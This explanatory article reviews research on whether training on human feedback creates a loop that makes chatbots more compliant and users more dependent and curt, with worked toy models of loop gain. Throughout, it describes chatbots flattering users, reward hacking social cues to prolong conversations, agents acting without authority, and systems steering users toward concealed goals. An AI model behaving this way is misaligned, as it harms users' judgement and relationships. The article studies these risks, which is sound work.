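# How training AI on human feedback can reinforce user dependence and extractive behaviour

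## Human feedback in training, and what dependence and extraction mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it to turn language models, which at first only continue text, into assistants that follow instructions. If people prefer an answer, training makes the model more likely to give answers like it.

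Several authors worry that earlier models may already have changed the people whose approval trains new ones. In the loop they describe, people would reward compliant answers, and training would make the next model more compliant. Using that model would then change people's habits and the feedback they give, which would train later models. If every step holds, chatbots and their users could drift together towards dependence and a more commanding way of dealing with others, without anyone having chosen either. Whether the steps hold is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on how feedback enters training.

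### From a comparison to a reward

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of documents. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes the result as a document generator, which post-training turns into a conversational assistant. RLHF is part of post-training and usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good example answers.

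Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write every difficult message to their partner, and now needs one saying that they will miss the partner's sister's wedding. The model produces two answers. Answer A is a warm, well-written message that is ready to send. In answer B, the model provides a rougher draft, asks what the user most wants the partner to understand, and suggests that it might be better to give this kind of news by phone. A rater reads both and picks A.

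Raters often mark such a choice on a scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early Anthropic project that used an eight-point scale, then reduced each mark to a binary signal before training. That signal records only which answer the rater preferred, not how strongly or why.

From many thousands of such results, developers fit a preference model, also called a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score $r$. The usual formula, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to Bradley and Terry's work on rankings in 1952, ties the scores to the chance that a person prefers A:

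$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is about 73%. Fitting adjusts the preference model until it gives high probability to the choices raters made. Only the difference between scores matters (adding ten to both leaves the prediction unchanged), so a score describes how an answer compares with its rivals. Lambert similarly notes that the chosen answer in the data is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative shown. Raters can't reward an answer like B if they never see one.

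The last step uses the score as a reward. The model writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the model so that high-scoring answers become likelier. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes the standard restraint, a penalty for straying from the version of the model that existed before this step. Training then maximises

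$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ its starting version. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the two versions differ in the answers they give, and $\beta$ sets how much that difference costs. The penalty is there because a preference model is only an approximation, and a model that chases its score too hard can end up with answers that score well and that people would dislike. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, drops the separate preference model and trains straight on the pairs. The raw material is the same.

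Neither procedure measures what happens to the user after the conversation. The rater who picked A could not know whether this was the user's first such message or their two hundredth, or what became of the relationship.

Developers also collect comparisons in rounds because, as Lambert explains, comparisons work best when they concern answers from the current model or a close relative. Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages. Under a typical contract, a data vendor might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, which seems too short for anyone's habits to change much. If changed habits do reach the data, they more likely do so across generations of models, over months or years.

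### Whose approval, and when they give it

Annotator feedback comes from people whom companies pay to judge answers. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference datasets behind the most popular models. Users give explicit feedback when they click a thumbs-up, react with an emoji or choose between two answers. Implicit signals come from behaviour that users don't intend as a rating, such as how long they continue a conversation or whether they return the next day.

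Annotators' ratings capture the effects of long-term use poorly, because annotators judge isolated exchanges under written instructions and never have to live with the consequences of the answers they prefer. Their own use of chatbots could still affect their ratings. Someone who has relied on an assistant for three years may have come to expect finished text and may give a lower rating to any response that asks a question first. A dataset that records only which answer was preferred would not show whether this happens.

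Chatbot users are not all equally likely to rate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, of whom 76% had given such a rating. Daily users were more likely to have done so than occasional ones, which is plausible, but the association was weak (0.166 on a scale where 1 is the maximum), and the sample of early adopters doesn't represent a wider population. The interface also skews ratings towards people who keep using the chatbot, because those who try it and leave no longer rate it. The pool of raters could therefore shift towards heavy users even if no individual's tastes changed, which makes it harder to show that use changes tastes.

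The same study points out that ChatGPT's users could not revise a rating once they had sent it. If our message-writer approves a draft tonight and realises in six months that they no longer know how to apologise unaided, the approval still stands. Thumbs ratings can capture a new appetite for ready-made messages, but they are much worse at capturing later regret.

Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined the feedback forms of 32 products in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*. They are more hopeful about user feedback and say it may be more representative than feedback from trained annotators. They also warn that a yes-or-no vote doesn't show what the person was responding to. A thumbs-up might mean that the user liked the tone, or that they were relieved not to have to think about the question.

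Implicit signals, such as return visits, are the most sensitive to dependence but the least useful for identifying it. The count of return visits rises just as much for a user who returns because the drafts are good as for one who returns every time because they cannot write to their partner without help. Such signals can also shape a model without being part of the reward. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes testing candidate models on a small share of users and looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Choosing which candidate to release on that basis also fits the product to people's behaviour, though more coarsely than training does.

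### How much training still rests on human feedback

Soon after ChatGPT's release, RLHF made up nearly all of post-training, according to the 2025 version of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. By 2026, developers were using it alongside several other methods. For mathematics and code, they increasingly use rewards that depend little on people's approval, because a program can check whether the answer is right or the tests pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools).

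Written specifications are another source. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and write that the document plays a crucial role in training. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, and an AI judge can then replace the human rater. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's work, treats the AI judge's choice as a possibly biased proxy for the human one. Human taste can still influence training indirectly through such a judge.

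Company documents from mid-2026 show that AI developers still use direct human feedback in training. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 5, released that July, that post-training aimed at the values in the constitution and that paid crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data in the post-training of the Gemini 3 Pro family.

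Training data can also include user interactions. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers must disclose whether they trained on data from user interactions with any of their products. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) says that it may train on chats when a user sends feedback, for example with the thumbs buttons, or otherwise agrees to it. Google lists user chats with its Gemini apps. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) answers "no" for interactions with Astra itself, which reached the European market the day after the document's date, and "yes" for the company's other products. It says that OpenAI may use interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex unless people opt out. It also lists three earlier OpenAI models as sources of synthetic training data.

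None of this gives a proportion, and the disclosures do not specify whether chats are used as text to learn from, as examples of realistic requests or as judgements of answers. Only the last is feedback in the sense that matters for the loop. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a research project that collects these summaries, found them vague and incomplete, and found none for 46 models. Lambert says that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* nevertheless states that most providers depend heavily on RLHF, but acknowledges that there is little transparency about the process.

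The topic of a conversation probably matters more than human feedback's overall share of training. The 2025 version of Lambert's book describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. No program can check whether a message to one's partner is the right one, so the reward for that sort of request has to come from somebody's preference, a written principle or an AI judge. We can therefore infer little about the weight of human feedback in personal advice from its declining use in mathematics and code.

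### Compliance, sycophancy, dependence and extraction

Compliance is doing or supplying what the user asks without resistance, question or condition, whether or not it serves the user. Answer A was compliant. People usually want compliance from software, and a model that refuses harmless requests is also at fault. Compliance becomes a problem when a model complies regardless of the circumstances. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) use "compliance bias" for the incentive that leads agents to proceed when they lack the information or authority to do so. For example, a payroll agent with this bias, told to "give Sarah a bonus", picks a Sarah and an amount instead of asking. They attribute the bias partly to raters who prefer confident, finished answers to hedged ones. The evidence they cite for this concerns chatbots that tailor answers to a user's views. They argue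 that the same explanation applies to agents, but say the connection is underexamined.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic tested for it by checking whether Claude would push back, keep its position when challenged, give praise in proportion to merit, and speak frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. OpenAI has used the word more broadly to include answers that fuel anger or urge impulsive acts.

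The message-writer example shows why compliance and sycophancy need separate names. Answer A is compliant without being sycophantic, because it contains no praise or inaccuracy, and the user stated no false belief and asked for no verdict on their conduct. It would have been sycophantic if the user had asked whether missing the wedding was fair to the partner and the model had said yes, even though everything else in the conversation suggested otherwise. A model can also be sycophantic without complying, by declining to write the message while assuring the user that their instincts are perfect. A developer could therefore remove all flattery and still have a product that writes all of this person's difficult messages.

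Dependence is reliance that the user finds hard to reduce and that harms their skill, judgement, relationships or wellbeing. Frequent use alone doesn't qualify. A person with dyslexia might draft every message with a chatbot for years and lose nothing by it. They would be dependent if they tried to write a message themselves, found that they couldn't, and were worse off for it. The researcher Myra Cheng, quoted in the Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, described the psychological harm at issue when she worried that people "will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations". Her worry is about what may happen, and counting messages can't confirm it or rule it out, because the count doesn't measure how hard users find it to cut back or whether they are harmed.

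Extractive behaviour, the loosest of these terms, means taking what one wants from an exchange while disregarding the other side. One use of the term is for systems that take attention, data or money at the user's expense. If a company rewarded its chatbot for return visits, and the chatbot therefore stopped suggesting that a user phone their partner, the chatbot would be extractive even if no engineer had intended it.

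A user is extractive when they learn to command without reciprocity. This shows up as an instrumental style, meaning terse orders with no politeness, explanation or repair (putting things right after a misunderstanding). "Shorter. Nicer. Redo it" is a sensible way to edit a draft with a chatbot, but the concern is that the same person might start talking to their partner that way. Extractive products and extractive users don't imply each other. A polite user can lose a lot of time and money to a product, and people could still learn to be curt from a free tool that isn't designed to hold their attention.

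### Weights, context and memory

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any input. In an ordinary chat product, they stay fixed between rounds of training. A chatbot can still seem to learn a user's preferences within minutes, because the input for each new reply includes the conversation so far. If a user asks three times for something shorter, the next draft is shorter even though the weights haven't changed. Memory features extend this effect over weeks by saving notes or past chats and adding the relevant parts to later conversations.

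Personal memory could make a chatbot harder to give up for someone who uses it to write messages, because the drafts sound more and more like them. Dependence could grow this way without retraining. But the adaptation is limited to one account and disappears when the user deletes the memory or moves to another product. Training changes the model for everyone who uses it afterwards, including people who have never rated an answer, and only training can carry one group's altered feedback into the next model. Opening a new account is a rough way to tell the two effects apart. If the chatbot is just as compliant there, personal memory is not the cause, but training may not be either, because the company may have rewritten its standing instructions to the model, which doesn't change the weights.

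The separation is not permanent, since companies can later train on what they have stored. ConductAtlas' *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, a third-party log of changes to Google's terms, records a March 2026 update that lets Gemini use memories and chats imported from other AI platforms to personalise its answers and to improve Google's services, including by training generative AI. In principle, a habit someone formed with one company's chatbot could end up in another company's model.

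## The stages of the loop as different authors state them

Researchers from several fields have described how AI models and their users might change each other over time. They agree that using a model can change people but disagree about how that change in turn affects the model, and some leave training out of their accounts.

### From curt prompts to curt dealings with people

*Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, *Communications Psychology*, 2026) comes closest to describing the full loop. Gu and colleagues start from a claim dating from the 1990s that people treat computers as social actors, and so bring to them the politeness and turn-taking they have learned with other people. They propose that habits now also travel in the opposite direction, so that the ways of communicating people pick up with large language models (LLMs) carry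 over into how they talk to other people and judge them. They call this "norm leakage".

Their mechanism has four stages. In instrumental prompting, the user gives terse commands and offers little in return. The model then gives a sycophantic response, a term they use for deference as well as flattery and unwarranted agreement. Habit reinforcement follows, because the terse style worked and the user had nothing to put right. In the last stage, norm leakage, the user carries the habit into dealings with people. Someone who types "Shorter. Nicer. Redo it" and immediately gets a better draft of a message to their partner has gone through the first three stages on a small scale. They would reach the fourth if they began to speak to their partner that way.

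Deference does most of the work in this sequence, so a model that stopped flattering people could still reward curt orders.

User ratings connect the sequence to training. Gu and colleagues argue that raters reward agreeable, deferential answers, that RLHF then makes models more agreeable, and that users who have become curt "provide further reinforcement for model deference". None of the studies they describe compares people's ratings before and after their habits changed, which would test that last step.

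Gu and colleagues use research on behavioural spillover, the tendency of habits from one setting to appear in another, to explain how a habit learned with software could affect how someone treats a partner or colleague. People who recycle at work, for example, are more likely to recycle at home. This may be because people dislike being inconsistent, or because they infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. Spillover is also more likely between settings that seem alike, and talking to an LLM resembles human conversation far more than talking to an old scripted chatbot did. Gu and colleagues worry most about heavy or vulnerable users, who might come to expect other people to be highly competent and have little will of their own, and could then find ordinary human resistance frustrating.

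Instrumental prompting, at least, is common. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, classed the user's tone as blunt in 81.5% of them and polite in 5.6%. It counted any request without softening language as blunt, so much of this bluntness may not have been unfriendly. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) found that the share of instructions containing politeness markers fell from 16.2% in 2023 to 10.9% in 2025. It offers the fairly innocent explanation that politeness softens the imposition of telling another person what to do, and a chatbot has no dignity to protect. In an experiment with 1,684 people, *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) found that politeness declined faster during sessions with an AI than during sessions between humans. These results fit the first stage, but they don't show that compliant answers caused the bluntness or that it spread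 any further.

Gu and colleagues wrote a perspective article, which proposes an idea and reviews existing evidence, and ran no new experiment. They cite experiments in which people judged or treated others worse after dealing with an AI, but most of these measured only short-term effects. They consider it unknown how large the effects are in ordinary life and how long they last. They also give reasons why leakage might be small. Some people may practise patience with AI, others may be blunt only with machines, and messaging apps already encouraged brevity.

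### Models that set limits

As a remedy, Gu and colleagues propose models with social boundaries. Such a model would stay neutral and non-subservient when a user issues blunt commands. It would respond to demeaning or exploitative prompts calmly and assertively instead of silently complying, and when a request was uncivil, it would state the norm at stake. It would be respectful but avoid flattery, unwarranted agreement and indiscriminate praise. It would also make clear that it is a machine, especially when it displays emotional cues or hands the user over to a human. Gu and colleagues want to protect how people habitually treat one another, and don't claim that politeness towards AI has value in itself.

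These proposals combine two strategies that could work against each other. Civil limits would improve the habit that carries over, while a clear boundary between human and machine would stop it from carrying over at all. But a chatbot that objects to rudeness may seem more like a person, and under the theory of spillover that Gu and colleagues use, habits are more likely to carry over when the two seem more similar. They accept that their remedies could have unintended effects, and suggest testing for these by comparing models tuned for maximum deference with models tuned for humility and non-subservience, and tracking how each model's users behave over time.

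Incentives are also a problem. If raters do prefer deference, they will give lower scores to a model that sets limits, and a developer will have to accept lower approval to keep it. More feedback of the same kind wouldn't produce such a model.

### Loops that run without retraining

Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, put the interface at the centre. They borrow from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with systems such as a thermostat, which reads the temperature, adjusts the heating and reads the temperature again. In their version, the AI takes the thermostat's place and the user takes the room's. The interface does two jobs: it presents the AI's output and records the user's response. They write one turn of the cycle as

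$$O(t+1) = f_{\mathrm{AI}}\big(O(t),\ \alpha \cdot I_{\mathrm{sensed}}(t)\big)$$

where $O(t)$ is the latest output, $I_{\mathrm{sensed}}(t)$ is what the interface records of the user's response, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly that response affects the next output. The function $f_{\mathrm{AI}}$ stands for whatever the system does with the two. It could be retraining, but it could equally be a recommendation engine updating its picture of one viewer.

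The word "sensed" matters because the record can differ from what the user wanted. In one of their examples, a video app hides its "not interested" button. A young viewer recognises a clip as harmful but can't find the button and keeps watching. The system treats the watching as interest, so the feedback is wrong even though the viewer's taste hasn't changed.

The five "stages" that Ibrahim and colleagues list are questions for someone assessing a product, not steps a user passes through. The assessor asks who the user is, which design features matter, what those features do to the user, how the effect changes over repeated cycles, and how often the system updates. On the fourth question, Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish reinforcing feedback, which amplifies a pattern, from optimising feedback, which pulls the system back towards its goal. Under reinforcing feedback, a feature that at first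 encourages an action may later demand it, as when endless scrolling turns into compulsive viewing.

Ibrahim and colleagues also apply the model to chatbots that give medical advice. Humanlike cues might lead people to disclose more and check less, but they leave open whether long familiarity makes a chatbot seem more like a person or more like a machine. They use the model to generate such hypotheses and don't test them. Only about a quarter of the 27 articles they reviewed dealt with long-term effects, mostly in passing, so they had little earlier work to draw on.

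Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) compare chatbots with social media feeds in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. Both observe what a person does, infer something about them, personalise what they see, influence them, and update in response to what they do next. A feed mostly observes clicks and rearranges existing posts, whereas a chatbot can receive the user's own explanation of what they fear and why they rejected the last suggestion, and can generate a new reply to fit.

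Li and colleagues call this closer connection between observation and influence "feedback-loop tightening" and attribute it to four features of chatbots. Generation lets the system alter the response itself, and semantic inference lets it draw cues from what people say. Persistent memory carries those cues into later sessions. Universality, their word for use across many areas of life, lets something a person reveals while asking about work shape advice about their marriage.

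One of their examples is a person who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others can't be trusted. Each reply may be kind, plausible and free of prohibited content. But over many sessions, the assistant may keep endorsing the same story in terms the person has accepted before, until the person finds alternatives harder to consider. The loop could also become extractive if agreeable replies encourage someone to return and reveal more, and the system then uses those disclosures to steer them towards an objective it conceals.

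In Li and colleagues' account, what changes is the context of the conversation, any stored memory, and the user's next request. They do not assume that the model's weights change. They offer as a hypothesis that the loop tightens, and acknowledge that the studies they cite do not establish a complete loop. Since neither this account nor the one by Ibrahim and colleagues needs retraining, a study that follows users of one fixed model for six months can support both, but it provides no evidence about later models.

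### A loop through what people write and do

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, describe a loop that requires retraining but not ratings. They use "delegation" to mean adopting an AI's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a decision that matters, with little checking, comparison or thought. Skipping a wedding because a chatbot said that would be fine is probably delegation, but asking it how people usually decline wedding invitations is not.

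Suppose the person who skipped the wedding later repeats the chatbot's opinion to a stranger on a forum, saying that close family never mind a missed wedding. A developer who collects the post will count it as human writing. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno distinguish this from model collapse, in which models lose information about the real world because developers repeatedly train them on text that models wrote. Developers can guard against model collapse by filtering out synthetic text or paying people for new writing. Those precautions don't help much if chatbots have changed what people think, because the new writing comes from the same population.

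They name three risks: people's decisions may become more alike, people may lose some of their capacity to deliberate for themselves, and they may absorb values that developers chose for them. They acknowledge that most of the studies they cite measure willingness to use AI or self-reported use, which doesn't establish that delegation in their strong sense is widespread. They also point out that AI advice can improve poor decisions and reach people who can't afford an expert.

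*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a related loop for beliefs that includes training on preferences. Models learn what people believe and repeat it back to them, which strengthens the belief, and the models then learn the strengthened belief. People mistake the model for an independent source, so they count their own opinion twice.

The main accounts differ in where they begin, what carries the effect, and whether it needs retraining.

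| Account | Where it begins | What carries the effect | Does it need retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Terse commands that a deferential model rewards | Users' habits, and the ratings that go into training | Not for habits to reach other people, but yes for them to reach later models |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A design feature, such as humanlike cues or a hidden button | The responses that the interface records | No |
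| Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno | A decision that a person hands over to an AI | Behaviour and writing that become training data | Yes, but without ratings |
| Li and colleagues | A system that observes a user and draws inferences | Context, memory and the user's next request | No |

### The five links

A loop that runs through human feedback has five links:

1. People reward compliance.
2. Training on their feedback makes models more compliant.
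3. Using those models changes people's habits.
4. People with changed habits give different feedback.
5. Developers train later models on that feedback.

Each of the accounts covers a different part of this chain.

| Link | Gu and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues | Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward for compliance | Yes | Any recorded response counts | No | Users accept agreeable replies and return |
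| 2. More compliant models | Yes, through RLHF | The system adapts, with or without training | No, training copies behaviour | The system adapts through context and memory |
| 3. Changed habits | Yes, including habits with other people | Yes, such as trust and compulsive use | Yes, people delegate judgement | Yes, such as beliefs and reliance |
| 4. Different feedback | Yes, but without a direct test | Yes, as new input | Different behaviour, no ratings | Yes, as the next request |
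| 5. Later training | Yes | Not required | Yes, on behaviour and writing | Not required |

Norm leakage branches off from the loop at the stage where use changes habits, and is not itself a link. It could do harm without ever affecting a model, and the loop could run for years without it if people were curt only to machines.

The fourth link gets the least attention, although the loop depends on it. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot whose users keep upvoting excessively apologetic replies. Retraining on those votes makes the chatbot more and more submissive, which the paper calls "feedback loop bias". The result may well be a worse product, but in this example rewarded compliance and repeated training are enough to produce it, even if what users want never changes.

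There are reasons to think that people's feedback might change. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that an ongoing relationship with an AI can alter both what a person wants and how they perceive what they are getting. The first changes the goal of training, and the second changes the signal that shows developers whether the model is meeting it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) presents a formal model of a similar idea, in which users' preferences shift between rounds of retraining. Both works give reasons to look for the fourth link, but neither measures it in people whose feedback then trained a model.

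### Why evidence for one link is not evidence for the loop

Loop gain is how much of a change in the model returns as a further change after one full pass through users and retraining. If any link in the loop passes on none of the change, the gain is zero, however strong the other links are. Whether a loop with some gain grows or dies out is a mathematical question.

A trial might find that people who use a very compliant chatbot for a month start writing curter messages to their colleagues. That would be good evidence that use changes habits. But if the users still rated answers as they did before, the loop would stop there. Even if their ratings changed, this might not affect training, because the company might rely on annotators who had never used the product, or on so many other signals that the difference disappeared. The finding would matter just as much to the colleagues whether or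 not the loop continued.

A link in the loop can also counteract it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) notes that developers typically train on preferences from single interactions, which is when relationship-seeking AI appears most appealing. It also reports that users grow to like more functional models over time. If long-term use makes people tire of relationship-seeking chatbots, their ratings could make the next model less relationship-seeking.

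Qiu and colleagues observed in 2025 that existing studies mostly examined AI's influence on people and neglected people's influence on AI. Studies of only the first influence can't show that the two form a loop, however consistent their results.

### Dependence and instrumental style take different paths

Dependence and instrumental style could both travel through the five links, but they would change different habits and leave different traces in the feedback.

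The dependence loop starts when people approve of answers that spare them effort or discomfort, and training produces more of those answers. Someone who has every difficult message written for them then gets less practice, or relies less on friends who might have helped. They return to the AI more often, and their ratings may favour finished text even more. For emotional reliance, Kirk and colleagues describe a cycle that can start before someone uses a chatbot. Loneliness or poor relationships often precede a strong attachment to an AI, which may then grow and weaken human bonds. They call it "social reward hacking" when an AI uses social cues to win short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, in ways that harm the user's long-term wellbeing. This can happen even if neither the user nor the system intends it.

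With instrumental style, people approve of a model that acts on bare commands, and training makes it better at doing so. People then lose practice in asking, explaining and repairing. This change would show first in how they write prompts, and its effect on their ratings is much less obvious. A curt user might reward deference, as Gu and colleagues suppose, but might equally find a fawning assistant a waste of time or stop rating answers at all.

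Dependence and extractive behaviour can occur separately. Someone can thank a chatbot warmly every evening and be unable to manage without it, while a programmer who only types orders may lose nothing when the service goes down. A remedy for one could also worsen the other. A warmer chatbot might encourage courtesy but be harder to leave, while a colder one might loosen users' attachment but give them more practice at issuing commands.

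The harm also falls on different people. A dependent user bears much of it, and could in principle notice and complain. A curt manner harms the user's partners, colleagues and shop assistants, who have no feedback button to press, so even a company that listened carefully to its users' regrets would learn little about the people they had been rude to.

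## Mathematical models of when the loop grows, settles or dies out

A mathematical model can show what would happen if chatbots changed people by a given amount, but not whether they do change people. The outcome is hard to guess without a model, because many self-reinforcing loops settle after a few rounds instead of growing indefinitely.

In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue that AI developers should write down mathematical models of how an AI and its users influence each other. They treat the AI and each user as two linked systems, where the output of one is the input of the other. Such a model lets researchers simulate an interaction, monitor it in real data, anticipate its effects on society and test ways to control it.

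### A worked illustration with invented numbers

Let $c$ be the share of a model's answers that are deferential, and $h$ the share of users who favour such answers. Suppose that

$$c = 0.3 + g h, \qquad h = 0.1 + k c$$

Here $g$ is how strongly training passes users' taste on to the model, and $k$ is how strongly the model changes users' taste. Ten percent of new users favour deference.

Set $g = 0.8$. Feedback from new users gives a model with $c = 0.38$. Now let $k = 0.5$. Once people are used to that model, 29% of them favour deference, and their feedback gives the next model $c = 0.53$. The two after that reach 0.59 and 0.62, and the loop settles near 0.63. Each rise is 0.4 times the one before, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. This product, $gk$, is the loop gain. For $g = 0.8$, the level at which the loop settles is

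$$c^* = \frac{0.38}{1 - gk}$$

| How users respond | Loop gain | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste doesn't change ($k = 0$) | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| They come to like deference ($k = 0.5$) | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| They tire of it ($k = -0.2$) | −0.16 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| They come to like it very quickly ($k = 1.5$) | 1.2 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 (ceiling) |

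If the gain exceeds 1, each change is larger than the last until every answer is deferential. With these starting values, a gain between 0.62 and 1 also reaches that limit. The changes shrink each round, but they still add up to more than the distance to the limit.

These results assume straight-line responses, which can't hold everywhere. A share can't exceed 1, so a straight line over the whole range can have a slope of at most 0.7 if it starts at 0.3, and at most 0.9 if it starts at 0.1. The largest gain would then be the product of these slopes, 0.63. (With $g = 0.8$, a share would exceed 1, though only at levels of $h$ that the 0.63 case never reaches.) A gain above 1 therefore requires users or training to respond steeply in one part of the range and weakly elsewhere. Such a loop can have a tipping point, below which deference fades and above which it grows.

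The illustration also assumes that all users are alike. If half of users changed with $k = 0.5$ and the other half didn't change, the loop would settle at about 0.48, or higher if the half that changed also gave most of the ratings. The illustration leaves out the competing goals that developers train for, such as accuracy, safety and written principles. If those goals halved the influence of users' taste, so that $g = 0.4$, the loop would settle at about 0.43.

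These equations make users' taste depend only on the latest model, whereas real habits take time to form. Dean and colleagues give a simple example of a model with memory, in which half of a viewer's attention span carries over from one video to the next and each video's quality adds to it. If half of users' old taste carried over in the same way, the second model in the 0.63 case would reach only 0.46 instead of 0.53, but the loop would settle at the same level. Measuring a slow loop for a single round would therefore underestimate it.

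### How users' taste reaches the model

The illustration assumes that training makes a model more deferential whenever more users favour deference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when something like this holds for one round of RLHF. They studied a narrow form of sycophancy, agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. For a model that training has fully optimised, the change in how often it agrees is

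$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\ e^{\eta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\eta r}\big]}$$

where $A$ is 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that doesn't, $r$ is the answer's reward, and $\eta$ is the strength of training (the inverse of the penalty weight $\beta$ in the earlier formula). The covariance and the average run over the answers that the model gave before RLHF. Agreement therefore increases if agreeing answers tended to earn more of the exponentially weighted reward. When training is gentle, it is enough to compare the average reward of agreeing answers with that of correcting answers. Strong training gives more weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can reverse the result.

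The effect is small if the original model almost never agreed with false beliefs, because training has little to amplify. The formula holds for any feature of an answer that can be scored on a bounded numerical scale, so it could also apply to compliance.

The reward model learns from raters' comparisons of answers, and only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can lead it to reward agreement as such. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer across these pairs. If the reward model fits raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers score higher on average when this number is positive. The number can be negative even if raters favour the agreeing answer in most pairs, because a few strong preferences for the correcting answer can outweigh many weak preferences for the agreeing one.

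This is a problem for the illustration, in which the model becomes more deferential even when only 10% of new users favour deference. If those 10% always pick the deferential answer and everyone else always rejects it, deference wins 10% of comparisons. With $\eta = 1$ and a original model that gave deferential answers 30% of the time, training would cut that share to about 5%. But if the other 90% have no preference and choose at random, deference wins 55% of comparisons, and its share rises to about 34%. The size of the group that likes deference matters less than whether everyone else dislikes it. If they do, the loop can't start until habits have changed enough for deference to win more comparisons than it loses.

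Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with users. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated and scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several candidate answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts as the number of candidates grew, and less common on the rest. Human feedback therefore favours agreement often enough to affect many conversations.

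They also conjecture, but did not test, that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because a user who holds a false belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it. Chatbot users who give thumbs ratings are rating answers to their own prompts, but most annotators are not. If the conjecture is right, user feedback would have a higher $g$ than annotator feedback even before anyone's habits changed.

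They derive a penalty to subtract from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. It is just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common, and otherwise changes the trained model as little as possible. It requires a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because a model can endorse a view by what it leaves out. The analysis treats raters' preferences as fixed, so it helps explain $g$ but not $k$.

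### Mixing in fresh human data

*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models a loop in which each AI learns from work people produced with the previous one. Each user has a fixed taste, such as how far to the left or right a news article should lean, and explaining it to the AI takes effort. People with common tastes accept the AI's default version. Those with less common tastes explain only part of what they want, and those with the most unusual tastes find it easier to work alone.

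As a result, people's work can become more alike even though their tastes haven't changed. An AI trained on that work starts from a narrower picture of what people want, which makes it harder to steer towards an unusual taste, so people's work becomes even more alike. Castro and colleagues call this a homogenization "death spiral". They prove for a broad class of cases that if everyone uses the AI and tastes have a limited range, everyone's work becomes identical after a finite number of rounds.

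Letting people work without the AI prevents this collapse. In simulations, variety then rises and falls in cycles. As the AI's output becomes more uniform, people with unusual tastes stop using it, and the work they do alone adds variety to the next round of training data. Adding selected human-made work to the training data in each round also helps, especially work that reflects the most distinctive tastes.

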